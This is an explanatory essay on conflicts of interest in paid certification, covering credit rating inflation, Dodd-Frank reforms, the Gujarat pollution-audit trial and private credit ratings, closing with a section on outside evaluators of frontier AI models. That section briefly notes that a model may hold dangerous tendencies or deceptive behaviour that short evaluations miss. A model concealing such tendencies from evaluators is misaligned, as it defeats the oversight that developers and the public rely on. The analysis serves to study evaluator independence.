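Without regulation, the agency studies all the bonds and gives AAA ratings to the sixty good ones. It collects $10 on each and spends $200 on research, for a profit of $400. It could not profit by rating every bond AAA, because investors would realise that the average bond was worth only $98, and no issuer would sell at that price.

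Now suppose a AAA rating saves the buyer $16 in capital costs. An agency that still does the research earns 60 × $26 − $200 = $1,360. If it skips the research and rates everything AAA, buyers will pay $98 + $16 = $114 for each bond, and the agency earns 100 × $14 = $1,400. Research was profitable before because it kept out bad bonds that would each have lost $20. The licence reduces that loss to $4, so keeping out forty bad bonds is now worth only $160, less than the $200 cost of the research.

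The agency in this example stops researching the bonds once the licence is worth more than $15. If the bonds were more complex and cost $4 each to research, it would stop at $10. This agrees with Opp and colleagues' finding that complex securities are more likely to have inflated ratings.

A small advantage can instead encourage research. If research cost $7 per bond, an unregulated agency would lose money by doing it. A licence worth $2 would make research just profitable, while rating everything AAA would still earn nothing. If the licence were worth $3, the agency would do better to skip the research and rate everything AAA.

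Nobody in the example is deceived, whereas in Bolton and colleagues' model an issuer gains from an inflated rating only if some investors trust it. Warning investors would reduce the inflation in that model. In the example, a bank that sees through the rating may still want it inflated, because it can then hold a riskier, higher-yielding bond against less capital. An agency known for easy AAA ratings may even attract business, as long as regulators keep recognising it.

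The losses fall partly on people who had no say in the purchase. A bank with too little capital puts its depositors, or whoever insures them, at risk. A Manhattan Institute paper on rating reform similarly argues that institutional investors' clients bear the losses when inflated ratings defeat the rules meant to limit risk.

### Evidence from commercial mortgages

The 2002 change let Stanton and Wallace test this explanation. If the licence mattered, AAA and AA commercial mortgage securities should have risen in price and number, while lower grades, which got less relief or none, should have changed less.

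Stanton and Wallace found that yields on AAA and AA commercial mortgage securities fell relative to those on corporate bonds with the same grades, whereas yields on BBB securities did not fall comparably. Agencies also began upgrading more securities into the favoured grades. Between 1998 and 2000, the odds that a rating change would raise a lower-rated security to AA or AAA were about a fifth as high for commercial mortgage securities as for residential ones, which they treat as unaffected by the rule. In 2002 the odds were about six times as high for commercial securities as for residential ones. By 2007 about 95 percent of outstanding commercial mortgage securities were rated AA or better, up from 86 percent in 1998.

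The subordination protecting the AAA tranches fell steadily, although the loans had not become safer. Across more than 51,000 loans, the average loan was between 65 and 70 percent of the property's value in every year from 1995 to 2008, and other measures of quality had no strong trend either. Stanton and Wallace calculate that the senior tranches of most 2005 deals would have lost nothing if those deals had kept the subordination levels of 2000.

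This is better evidence of rating inflation than residential mortgages can provide, because residential loans were getting worse at the same time. The evidence that the capital rule caused the inflation is weaker. Subordination had been falling since 1997, although banks may have anticipated the rule, which regulators had been preparing for some years. The yield comparison begins in July 2002, six months after the rule took effect, so it doesn't cover yields before the rule. The gap in upgrades had almost disappeared by 2004, years before the boom ended.

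A further difficulty is that by 2007 banks held only 8.5 percent of the securities, while insurance companies held half. Life insurers' capital requirements for these securities did not change in 2002, and were the same for AAA, AA and A. Insurers did have a strong reason to prefer securities to whole loans, which required at least seven times as much capital as AAA securities, but that had been true since at least 1997. Banks could still have moved prices if they were the highest bidders for AAA tranches.

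Stanton and Wallace argue that naive investors cannot explain the results, since institutions owned over 90 percent of the market. But institutions also bought most of the CDOs that collapsed, and many of them seem to have believed the ratings. In *What is subordination about*, An and colleagues also find that subordination in commercial deals was only weakly related to credit risk. They suggest that it partly reflected the balance of power among issuers, agencies and investors, which would be closer to catering. Catering is compatible with the licence explanation, because a licence makes a high rating more valuable to the client and so lets an agency earn more by giving in to the client.

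### What else a regulator could use

A regulator that ignores ratings still needs some measure of risk. Before 2002, a bank had to hold the same capital against a AAA commercial mortgage security as against a BBB one, so it could earn a higher yield on the riskier security without holding more capital. Efing (2013) argues that truthful ratings let a regulator restrain risky investment by banks without reducing investment overall. In his model, rules that don't use ratings are better if the agency and the bank collude, but the best policy is to keep ratings in the rules and discipline the agencies.

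In a 1999 article, Partnoy proposed using credit spreads instead of ratings. A bond's credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand over a safe government bond, and it responds to news faster than a rating does. But spreads also respond to panic. Stanton and Wallace report that during the crisis, the prices of contracts insuring subprime mortgage securities implied that more than 100 percent of the underlying loans would default. A capital rule based on such prices would have made banks raise money or sell assets in the middle of a panic.

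Banks could also judge risk themselves, but a bank that sets its own risk estimates has at least as much reason to be lenient as an agency paid by the issuer. A small bank may also lack the staff to do it well. Supervisors can check the estimates, but they then need much of the expertise they had relied on the agencies to provide.

These objections are reasons for caution in removing ratings, but they do not support the 2002 rule, which required banks to hold five times as much capital for a BBB security as for one rated AA. Smaller differences in required capital between grades would reduce the reward for inflating a rating at any one boundary.

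### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to replace references to ratings in their rules with "appropriate" substitutes. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, judges these substitutions most successful in bank supervision. A bank must now satisfy itself that a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay and that the risk of default is low, and must do more research on large or complex investments. It may consult ratings, but it must also consider other evidence and make the final decision itself.

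The SEC dropped the minimum credit ratings it had set for securities held by money market funds. Each fund's board must instead find that a security carries "minimal credit risks", after considering the issuer's finances, access to cash, ability to pay in a crisis and competitive position. Funds must still report ratings to the SEC in some circumstances.

Many references to ratings survived. When Partnoy wrote, federal laws on highway and water projects still required an investment-grade rating for certain loans, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a cutoff at BBB−. The Act did not apply to regulators abroad or to state law, which continued to restrict some public investments on the basis of ratings. The international standards for bank capital still used ratings for some securitised debt. European Union law takes a milder approach. Langenbucher (2026)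 summarises it in *AI Gatekeepers* as a requirement that public institutions' rules should not trigger "sole or mechanistic reliance" on ratings.

Moody's shares rose by about 355 percent between the signing of the Act and January 2017, roughly three times as much as the American stock market. Shareholders evidently did not think the Act had destroyed the agency's business. But the removal of ratings' legal privileges was so incomplete that the rise in Moody's shares is poor evidence of what ratings would be worth without any.

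Private contracts preserve much of the demand for ratings. Like bank regulators, pension fund trustees who hire an investment manager need a simple limit on the risks that someone else takes. A minimum rating provides one, but it also gives the manager a reason to choose the riskiest bond that qualifies. Partnoy found such minimums in the investment policies of states, counties, cities and universities. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, went further in 2015 and accepted ratings only from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

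Sibthorpe adds in *Finishing What Congress Started* that the iBoxx bond indices, which S&P owns and many funds use as benchmarks, count ratings only from the same three agencies. Sibthorpe is an executive at a competitor, Morningstar DBRS, but the rules of an index are easy to check. In a sample of 5,588 American investment-grade corporate bonds at the end of 2024, S&P had rated 94 percent and Moody's nearly 99 percent. An issuer that wanted its bonds in these indices and funds had little choice but to hire at least one of the three agencies, though issuers may also have hired S&P and Moody's because investors trust their judgement.

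## Changing who pays the certifier, who chooses it and who checks it

Even if ratings are taken out of the law, an issuer still picks the agency, pays it and can go elsewhere next time. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) doubts that serious reform is possible without changing this. Coffee would either let someone other than the issuer choose the agency or encourage agencies that charge investors. Because the worst failures involved structured products, Coffee thinks intrusive rules could apply to those alone.

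### Flat fees paid in advance

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then the attorney general of New York, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch on fees for rating RMBS. The agencies would charge a bank for reviewing a deal even if the bank then hired somebody else to rate it.

Bolton and colleagues recommend charging issuers in advance to remove the immediate reward for a good rating. They would also require every rating to be published, so that issuers could not hide bad ones. Advance fees should reduce ratings shopping a little even without that requirement, because issuers would pay for each extra opinion.

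Under this remedy, an agency can still lose repeat business by refusing a good rating. In the earlier example of a large client, an agency that refused lost a fee of 1.5 and another 1 in profit from the client's next two deals. With a flat fee, it would lose only the 1. The expected cost of a lie was 1.8 in normal times, so the agency would now tell the truth. In a boom that cost fell to 0.9, so the agency would still lie to keep the client. Flat fees therefore offer the least protection in a boom with a few dominant clients, which is a fair description of the mortgage market in 2006. The Cuomo agreement provides little evidence of whether flat fees work, because banks had almost stopped issuing new subprime securities by the time the agencies signed it.

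Another objection, from Pollrich and Strausz, is that a certifier can respond to a rule about fees by changing what it discloses. Suppose half of all goods are worth $100 to buyers and $80 to their owners, and the other half are worth $40 to buyers and nothing to their owners. Without a certifier, buyers would pay at most the average of $70, so the owners of the better goods would not sell.

If the fee can depend on the result, the certifier publishes the exact quality of every good and charges $20 for a top certificate and nothing for a low one. All the goods sell, and the certifier earns $10 on average.

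Now suppose a regulator insists on a flat fee. The certifier charges everybody $10 and announces that it will give the top certificate to all the better goods and, at random, to one in five of the poor ones. A sixth of the goods with a top certificate are then poor, so buyers pay $90 for them. The owner of a better good keeps $80 after the fee, which is just enough to make selling worthwhile. The owner of a poor good gets $90 one time in five and $40 otherwise, which averages $50, or $40 after the fee. Every good still sells and the certifier still earns $10, but buyers know less about what they are buying.

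The result looks like rating inflation, although buyers are not deceived and pay the right price on average. It may even save money if precise testing is expensive. Pollrich and Strausz deliberately leave out misreporting, so they do not dispute Bolton and colleagues' reason for wanting flat fees. Their result also requires that the certifier can redesign its disclosure rule. A rating agency would struggle to do that openly, since thousands of contracts refer to its existing grades. It could still make those grades less informative by doing less research, and a flat fee gives it no reason to do more, even though it removes one reason to lie.

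### Charging investors

An agency that charges investors doesn't need to please issuers, but it again faces the problem of free riding, and investors have their own interests in how bonds are rated. Coffee argues that many fund managers want inflated ratings because these let them hold risky bonds with high yields, and that a rating also protects a manager from legal blame if the bond fails. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, an opinion article, adds that investors' interests conflict, since some would gain from a higher rating and others from a lower one. When issuers pay, everybody at least knows that the bias is towards higher ratings.

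The article proposes instead that investment banks jointly own and fund an agency, because they benefit from a liquid market and would keep one another honest. This seems optimistic, since about a dozen banks arranged most mortgage securities before 2008, and all of them profited from lenient ratings.

An investor-paid agency is also hard to start because, as Coffee points out, a new agency cannot win clients without a record of reliable ratings, which it cannot build without clients.

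In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) make a less obvious argument for charging sellers. When sellers decide whether to request a test, buyers learn something from the sellers who don't. Suppose one good in five is high quality. A high-quality good costs $55 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a low-quality good costs nothing to make and is worth $40. Only the seller knows a good's quality. A monopoly certifier can test goods accurately at no cost to itself.

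If sellers buy the test, the certifier charges $45. Sellers of high-quality goods pay because they could not otherwise get $100. Sellers of low-quality goods do not pay, so buyers can identify those goods by the missing certificate without anybody testing them. Every good sells at the right price, and the certifier earns an average of $9 per good.

If buyers decide whether to test, they learn nothing about quality from the absence of a test. Sellers of high-quality goods ask for $70, and so do a quarter of the low-quality sellers. A buyer who sees a price of $70 therefore has an even chance of getting a high-quality good. These buyers pay the certifier $15 for a test three times in seven. Low-quality goods that fail go unsold. Averaged across all goods in the market, this wastes about $3.40 per good, and the certifier earns only about $2.60.

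If the certifier lowered its fee to $5, only about one low-quality seller in 40 would ask for the high price. But the certifier profits most when buyers are as unsure as possible about quality, because that is when they value a test most.

Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is always honest. They therefore conclude only that switching to investor payment makes sense if corruption is significantly worse when issuers pay. They also point out that the seller of a poor product would be just as willing to bribe a certifier hired by buyers. Their argument is weaker for mortgage securities than for ordinary goods, because an arranger that doesn't know the quality of its loans reveals less by staying silent.

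Subsidising the test also changes the argument, because buyers can then check often enough to deter false claims. Many consumer organisations work this way. Stiftung Warentest, a German testing body with state support, used to order products from their manufacturers. After finding that some manufacturers had tampered with the samples, it switched to buying products in shops.

The best evidence on what happened when the payer changed comes from the early 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970 and S&P did so in 1974, so for about four years issuers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors. After S&P began charging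 issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Using Moody's as a comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings, such as the recession at the time. The increase in S&P's ratings appeared only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. This makes it less likely that S&P raised its ratings because issuers now showed it reassuring information. The pattern is good evidence that payment affected the ratings, but weaker evidence that payment made them less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before.

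### Letting somebody else choose

A fee from the issuer does less harm if the issuer cannot choose who receives it. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have applied this idea to structured products. A board supervised by the SEC, with a majority of investor representatives, would have chosen the agency for each product's first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from any agency.

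The amendment did not survive negotiations with the House of Representatives. The Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea and to act on its findings. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never set up an assignment system.

One objection is that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has little reason to do it well. The board could send more deals to the more accurate agencies, but accuracy is hard to measure because defaults on highly rated securities are rare for years and then many happen at once. Investors might also trust an assigned rating too much because a public body had picked the agency. Without a trial on ratings, nobody knows how much these reasonable worries matter, but there has been a large trial with pollution auditors.

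### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. In 2009 and 2010 four economists and the state's pollution regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*.

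The old system already had many of the safeguards reformers usually ask for. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that broke the rules.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time). A proper audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, with textile plants at the upper end, so many auditors probably never took all the required samples. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not make money from accurate reports. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

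The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. Technical staff, mostly from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after one visit in five, typically within about six days. The auditors knew that their readings might be checked. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks.

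| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee for a year's audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; 35,000 to 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat checks for quality control | None | One visit in five |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
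| Independent particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows concern particles in chimney smoke. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors put almost three quarters of plants in this band, while independent measurements put fewer than a fifth there. True emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, the gap between the two figures shrank by more than half, and there were similar improvements for the other pollutants.

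Auditors in the new system still filed some false reports, but across all pollutants they were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups that were still operating and willing to take part. Plants in the new system emitted 28 percent less than the others, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. Many factories already owned treatment equipment that they were not using. More honest reports gave them a reason to switch it on, because the regulator had the power to punish plants that broke the law and could now find out which ones did.

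A second part of the trial suggests that extra scrutiny alone would have done less. At half the plants, the researchers raised the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed only a small fall in their pollution. The fall was not statistically significant, though the trial does not rule out some benefit.

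The results are hard to apply elsewhere mainly because the researchers changed several things at once. Random assignment removed the auditor's fear of losing a client. Central payment took the fee out of the plant's control and nearly doubled the amount, so auditors could afford to take the samples. Repeat checks made a false reading more likely to be caught, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. A government therefore cannot learn from the trial which of these changes it could leave out. For instance, random assignment at the old average fee of 24,000 rupees might have given textile plants an independent auditor who still couldn't afford to test anything.

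Gujarat adopted the central ideas statewide in January 2015. A computer system now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed charge. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, reports that the new rules also provide for double-checking the auditors' work.

Pollution is much easier to check than credit risk. A second engineer with the same instruments can find out within a week whether the first told the truth, but an honest AAA rating may look the same as a dishonest one for years. A second team of analysts can still check whether the first used defensible assumptions. Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams at the same agency suggests that such a check would have found many problems before 2007.

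The United States has tried something like this for structured products, but without a central fund. An SEC rule requires issuers to give other rating agencies the same data as the agency they hired, so that those agencies can publish competing opinions. Unlike the second checks in Gujarat, these opinions are unpaid, and GlobalCapital's article calls the rule a disappointment because agencies have shown little interest in rating deals for free.

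### Fines, lawsuits and lost business

Governments can also make bad ratings more expensive for the agency without changing how it is paid or chosen. The largest penalties for the mortgage ratings came from settlements. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It paid a further $125 million to CalPERS, which brought the total to the $1.5 billion mentioned earlier. In January 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

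S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts that is useful evidence about why ratings were inflated. It acknowledged that it had decided when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model based partly on how they would affect its relationships with issuers. Studies that compare one deal with another would miss this kind of catering. Moody's acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some AAA ratings than the one it had published.

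Whether such fines deter inflated ratings in future depends on how likely and prompt they are. In the earlier example of a boom, an agency gained 1.5 by lying and expected to lose only 0.9. A fine of about 6.7 for every lie that came to light would have made honesty worthwhile. If prosecutors won only half their cases, the fine would have had to be about 13.3, and higher still if it came years later. S&P settled about eight years after it issued the ratings, and its shareholders paid rather than the managers who had made the decisions.

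The Dodd-Frank Act tried to make lawsuits a more immediate threat to the agencies, but the market's dependence on their ratings made it hard to hold them to account. The Act repealed an exemption that had protected agencies from liability for ratings quoted in the documents issuers file when they sell securities to the public. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose those ratings, so they could not sell new asset-backed securities to the public until the SEC's staff waived the requirement.

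More liability can also make ratings worse by pushing them too low. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the Act, agencies gave lower corporate bond ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Investors also learned less from downgrades than before.

The likely reason is that the agencies were protecting themselves. Prosecutors and journalists notice a high rating that ends in default, but hardly anybody complains about a low rating on a company that survives. An agency that fears blame may therefore choose a low grade even when its evidence supports a higher one. Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect. These effects were in corporate bonds,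 but the worst rating inflation had been in structured products, where some extra caution might have been welcome.

Losing its reputation can also lead a certifier to ease its standards. Baghai and Becker found that S&P did this to win back commercial mortgage business it had lost after July 2011, when it withdrew its ratings from a $1.5 billion deal just before the sale closed.

In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating the main type of commercial mortgage deal for a year, under a settlement in which S&P also agreed to pay more than $77 million. The SEC had found, among other things, that S&P misled investors about how it calculated whether borrowers' income would cover their loan payments. Losing a year of business is a more direct penalty than a fine, but Baghai and Becker's results suggest that regulators should watch an agency most closely when it returns to the market, because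 the agency then has clients to win back.

### Private credit, 2025–2026

Private credit consists of loans that companies get directly from investment funds and insurers, without selling bonds to the public. Ratings of these loans can be used to test whether the old conflicts of interest persist, because the agencies are often smaller and the investor sometimes pays. The disputed ratings are private ones, which the public does not see.

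American life insurers have a strong reason to want such ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state insurance regulators, treats an unrated loan as belonging to the riskiest class, so the insurer must hold a lot of capital against it. With few exceptions, the NAIC treats ratings from all recognised agencies the same. An insurer that finds a more generous agency can therefore hold the same loan with less capital.

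The dispute, which began with an NAIC study of these ratings, is among the subjects of the *Financial Times* articles in Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026). Scope is a European competitor of the agencies concerned, so it had a reason to choose critical articles. The number of privately rated securities held by American insurers rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, by which time smaller agencies had rated 86 percent of them. The NAIC has an office that assesses loans itself, and private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the office's assessments. The difference was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

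The study also followed 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating in 2023. Eighty percent got a higher grade and 4 percent got a lower one. Eight rose by six notches or more, and all eight had ratings from small agencies.

These figures are weaker evidence against the agencies than they seem. An insurer pays for a second opinion mainly when it expects a better one. Because of this rating shopping, most of the changes would be upgrades even if the NAIC's office and the agencies were equally accurate. The NAIC's office could also be too strict.

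In May 2025 Fitch used the study to criticise its smaller rivals. One of them, KBRA, called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of using it to gain market share. The NAIC had by then taken the study off its website, saying the analysis needed clarification. That October the Bank for International Settlements nevertheless warned that ratings of insurers' private loans might be systematically inflated, because smaller agencies could face commercial pressure to be generous. One research firm estimated that life insurers would need $30 billion to $35 billion more capital if the NAIC's own assessments replaced the private ratings.

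Egan-Jones, the small agency that earned its income from subscribers in 2011, has attracted the most criticism. It issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or more than three per analyst every week. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) puts its 2025 output at over 3,200 ratings of private deals, with about 25 analysts.

The company replied that its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal, not counting simpler work such as updating old ratings. At that pace, 20 analysts handling one deal at a time could rate fewer than 400 new deals a year. Either most of the company's ratings were simpler work, or its analysts worked on many deals at once.

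Egan-Jones also says that far fewer of its privately rated borrowers have defaulted than its ratings implied. Its public ratings of 1,170 companies differed from another large agency's by an average of only 0.19 notches. That small difference is reassuring about its methods, but it covers only ratings that everybody can see. The default record would be more convincing after a severe recession, which the modern private credit market has not yet been through.

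Having investors pay for ratings does not assure independence when the investor is an insurer whose capital requirement depends on the grade. Such an insurer wants a high rating for much the same reason as an issuer does. The company's main defence, that investors rather than issuers pay for most of its ratings, "thereby assuring independence", therefore fails for these clients. Partnoy's regulatory licence has in effect moved the conflict of interest from issuers to investors, and making investors pay cannot remove it. The people who lose if the rating is wrong are the insurer's policyholders, who neither choose the agency nor see the rating.

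Evidence about losses also suggests that the ratings are too high, and it is more persuasive than a comparison with the NAIC's opinions. Segram (2026), in *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit’s Vulnerabilities*, cites Columbia Business School research suggesting that privately rated bonds become impaired about twice as often as public bonds with the same grade. A bond is impaired when its owner no longer expects to get all the money back. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) also reports a study that found the ratings systematically understate risk. This evidence cannot distinguish lenient agencies from shopping or from honest mistakes about unfamiliar borrowers.

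Individual failures are harder to interpret, because any agency can miss a fraud. KBRA gave a AAA rating to the safest debt of Tricolor, a lender to car buyers with poor credit, months before Tricolor went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations of fraud. Egan-Jones says that the large agencies also misjudged Tricolor and First Brands, a car parts maker that failed soon afterwards.

Regulators have so far acted mostly against one company, Egan-Jones. Bermuda, where many insurers keep their reserves, removed it from its list of recognised agencies in January 2026. In March the SEC, which was reviewing the company's application to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, questioned whether it had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". In 2013 the SEC had barred Egan-Jones from rating these securities for at least 18 months over misstatements about its experience.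 The company pointed out that the review did not affect its other licences.

The wider response has been more cautious. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said that the growing use of private ratings needed monitoring. The European Union's rules on rating agencies do not cover private ratings, and its markets regulator has asked for evidence on whether secrecy weakens market discipline. British insurers already may not use a private rating in place of their own assessment. KBRA's chief rating officer said the agency would welcome full regulation of its private ratings, and several people at the agencies told the *Financial Times* that they would happily publish them. If so, the secrecy now benefits borrowers and investors more than the agencies.

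In the United States, the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, September 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). It has also scrutinised the credit risk in data centres that insurers help to finance (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). In October it was examining rated note feeders, which let an insurer invest in a private credit fund by buying rated debt instead of a direct share. Moody's says these vehicles save capital but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

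None of this amounts to a repeat of the 2008 crisis. *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in October that private credit did not seem to be adding to the risks to the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information about it. Outsiders cannot supply much of that information while the ratings stay private. Investors in public bonds can at least compare an agency's ratings with its competitors' and with how the bonds later perform.

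## When AI developers pay outside evaluators

Outside assessments of AI models resemble private credit ratings in that a confidential contract usually determines what the public sees. A developer hires or invites an evaluator, lets it test a model for a few days or weeks, and summarises the results in a report published with the model. The developer wants a reassuring result for much the same reasons that a bank wanted a AAA rating, so it is natural to expect assessments to be inflated as ratings were.

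### Who tests the models and on what terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers' paid arrangements with outside evaluators worked at the start of 2026. It concentrates on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best available. Many of its contributors work for evaluators, so they know the contracts first-hand, but their employers would gain if audits became compulsory.

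Most private evaluators are small non-profits with a speciality. Apollo Research, for example, looks for deception by models, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. Apollo had 15 to 20 staff, and METR, which has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, had 21 to 50. The government-run UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Probably only a few hundred people in total evaluate frontier models full time.

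Private evaluators get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits.

Developers decide how much an evaluator can see. Usually the evaluator sends questions to a model over the internet and studies the answers, as any customer could. In a few pilots, evaluators have also seen some of a model's written reasoning or tested versions without the normal safeguards. They have rarely, if ever, been able to examine training data or a model's internal workings, and they have seldom gotten access more than a few weeks before release.

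Developers also have a large say in what gets published. They negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and the contract sets the scope of the tests and what the evaluator may publish. Most results reach the public through a system card, the developer's own report on a new model. Some system cards name the evaluators, but Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without saying who did it. METR and other evaluators sometimes publish fuller accounts themselves.

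OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI, a research group, kept a conflict of interest hidden for a time. In November 2024, Epoch published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until December, when OpenAI announced a record score of more than 25 percent. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. It admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them.

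In April 2025 Epoch tested the model OpenAI had by then released and reported a score of about 10 percent. The two tests may have differed in the computing power allowed, the problems included and the version of the model, so the gap does not show that the first score was false. Epoch published this unwelcome figure despite OpenAI's funding. But readers of the benchmark's first version did not know about the funding, so they could not take it into account.

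### The argument from credit ratings

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. The full argument by analogy with credit ratings has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The evaluator has room for judgement.
3. Readers cannot check the report.
4. Failures come to light late, or nobody can trace them to the evaluator.
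5. The penalty for a bad report is smaller than the business at stake.
6. Evaluators will therefore give developers better reports than the evidence warrants.

Mortgage ratings met all five conditions. The argument does not depend on anybody lying, since lax testing or selective publication would have the same effect. But the argument is much weaker if a premise fails. For example, an evaluator whose mistakes everybody noticed within a week would have good reason to be careful, whoever paid it.

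### Choice, payment and access

Developers choose their private evaluators and pay some of them. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs access to the next model, because without it the evaluator has little to offer donors or readers. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may avoid damaging findings to keep that access. Rating agencies depended less on cooperation, since they could rate a company's bonds from its published accounts.

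An evaluator with few clients is under more pressure to soften its reports. Suppose it earns all its income from five equal clients, a harsh report loses the client half the time, and being caught softening a report would lose all five. A harsh report then costs 10 percent of income on average, so the evaluator does better by being honest only if a soft report has more than a 10 percent chance of exposure. For a rating agency with 1,000 equal clients, that threshold is 0.05 percent. The banks that arranged mortgage securities were also few, but the agencies earned much of their income from other companies.

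Philanthropy reduces the pressure if donors would also abandon a dishonest evaluator. If developers supply only a fifth of the evaluator's income, each client provides 4 percent of it, and the threshold falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. This benefit disappears if donors stop funding an evaluator that developers have shut out. Donors who give because they worry about AI may also welcome alarming findings, which would bias reports in the opposite direction.

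Government institutes don't need fees or donations, and the British and American ones have had deeper access than most private evaluators. But when Brundage and colleagues wrote, developers took part voluntarily. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may also be reluctant to embarrass them.

### Judgement and checking

Evaluators have at least as much room for judgement as rating agencies had. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Evaluators use different tests and often don't state what would count as a pass. A clean result may mean that a model is safe or that the evaluator did not look hard enough, because the model could behave worse than anything the evaluator found.

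A developer can take advantage of this without pressuring the evaluator. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency that an evaluator has a 10 percent chance of discovering on each day of testing. The evaluator has an 88 percent chance of finding it in 20 days, but only a 41 percent chance in 5. By allowing one working week instead of four, the developer makes a clean report much more likely, even if the evaluator is honest. The client therefore largely decides how hard the evaluator looks, whereas in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model the rating agency makes that decision itself.

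Readers can check some claims far more easily than a buyer could check a CDO. Once a model is public, anybody can test whether it writes good code or refuses dangerous requests, and many people do. But outsiders cannot test models that a developer uses only internally, and they cannot be sure the public model is the one the evaluator saw, because developers change models without notice. Evaluators have occasionally checked things that outsiders cannot see. METR, for instance, read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

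### Late failures and weak penalties

How soon an evaluator's mistake comes to light depends on the claim. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something, a user may prove otherwise within days. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is low is harder to disprove. It is like a AAA rating, but without a long record of defaults to check it against. Suppose evaluators approve 50 models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is about 60 percent, and the evaluators would then appear to have a perfect record. If a disaster did happen, an evaluator could plausibly blame a later update, a customer or a risk outside its contract.

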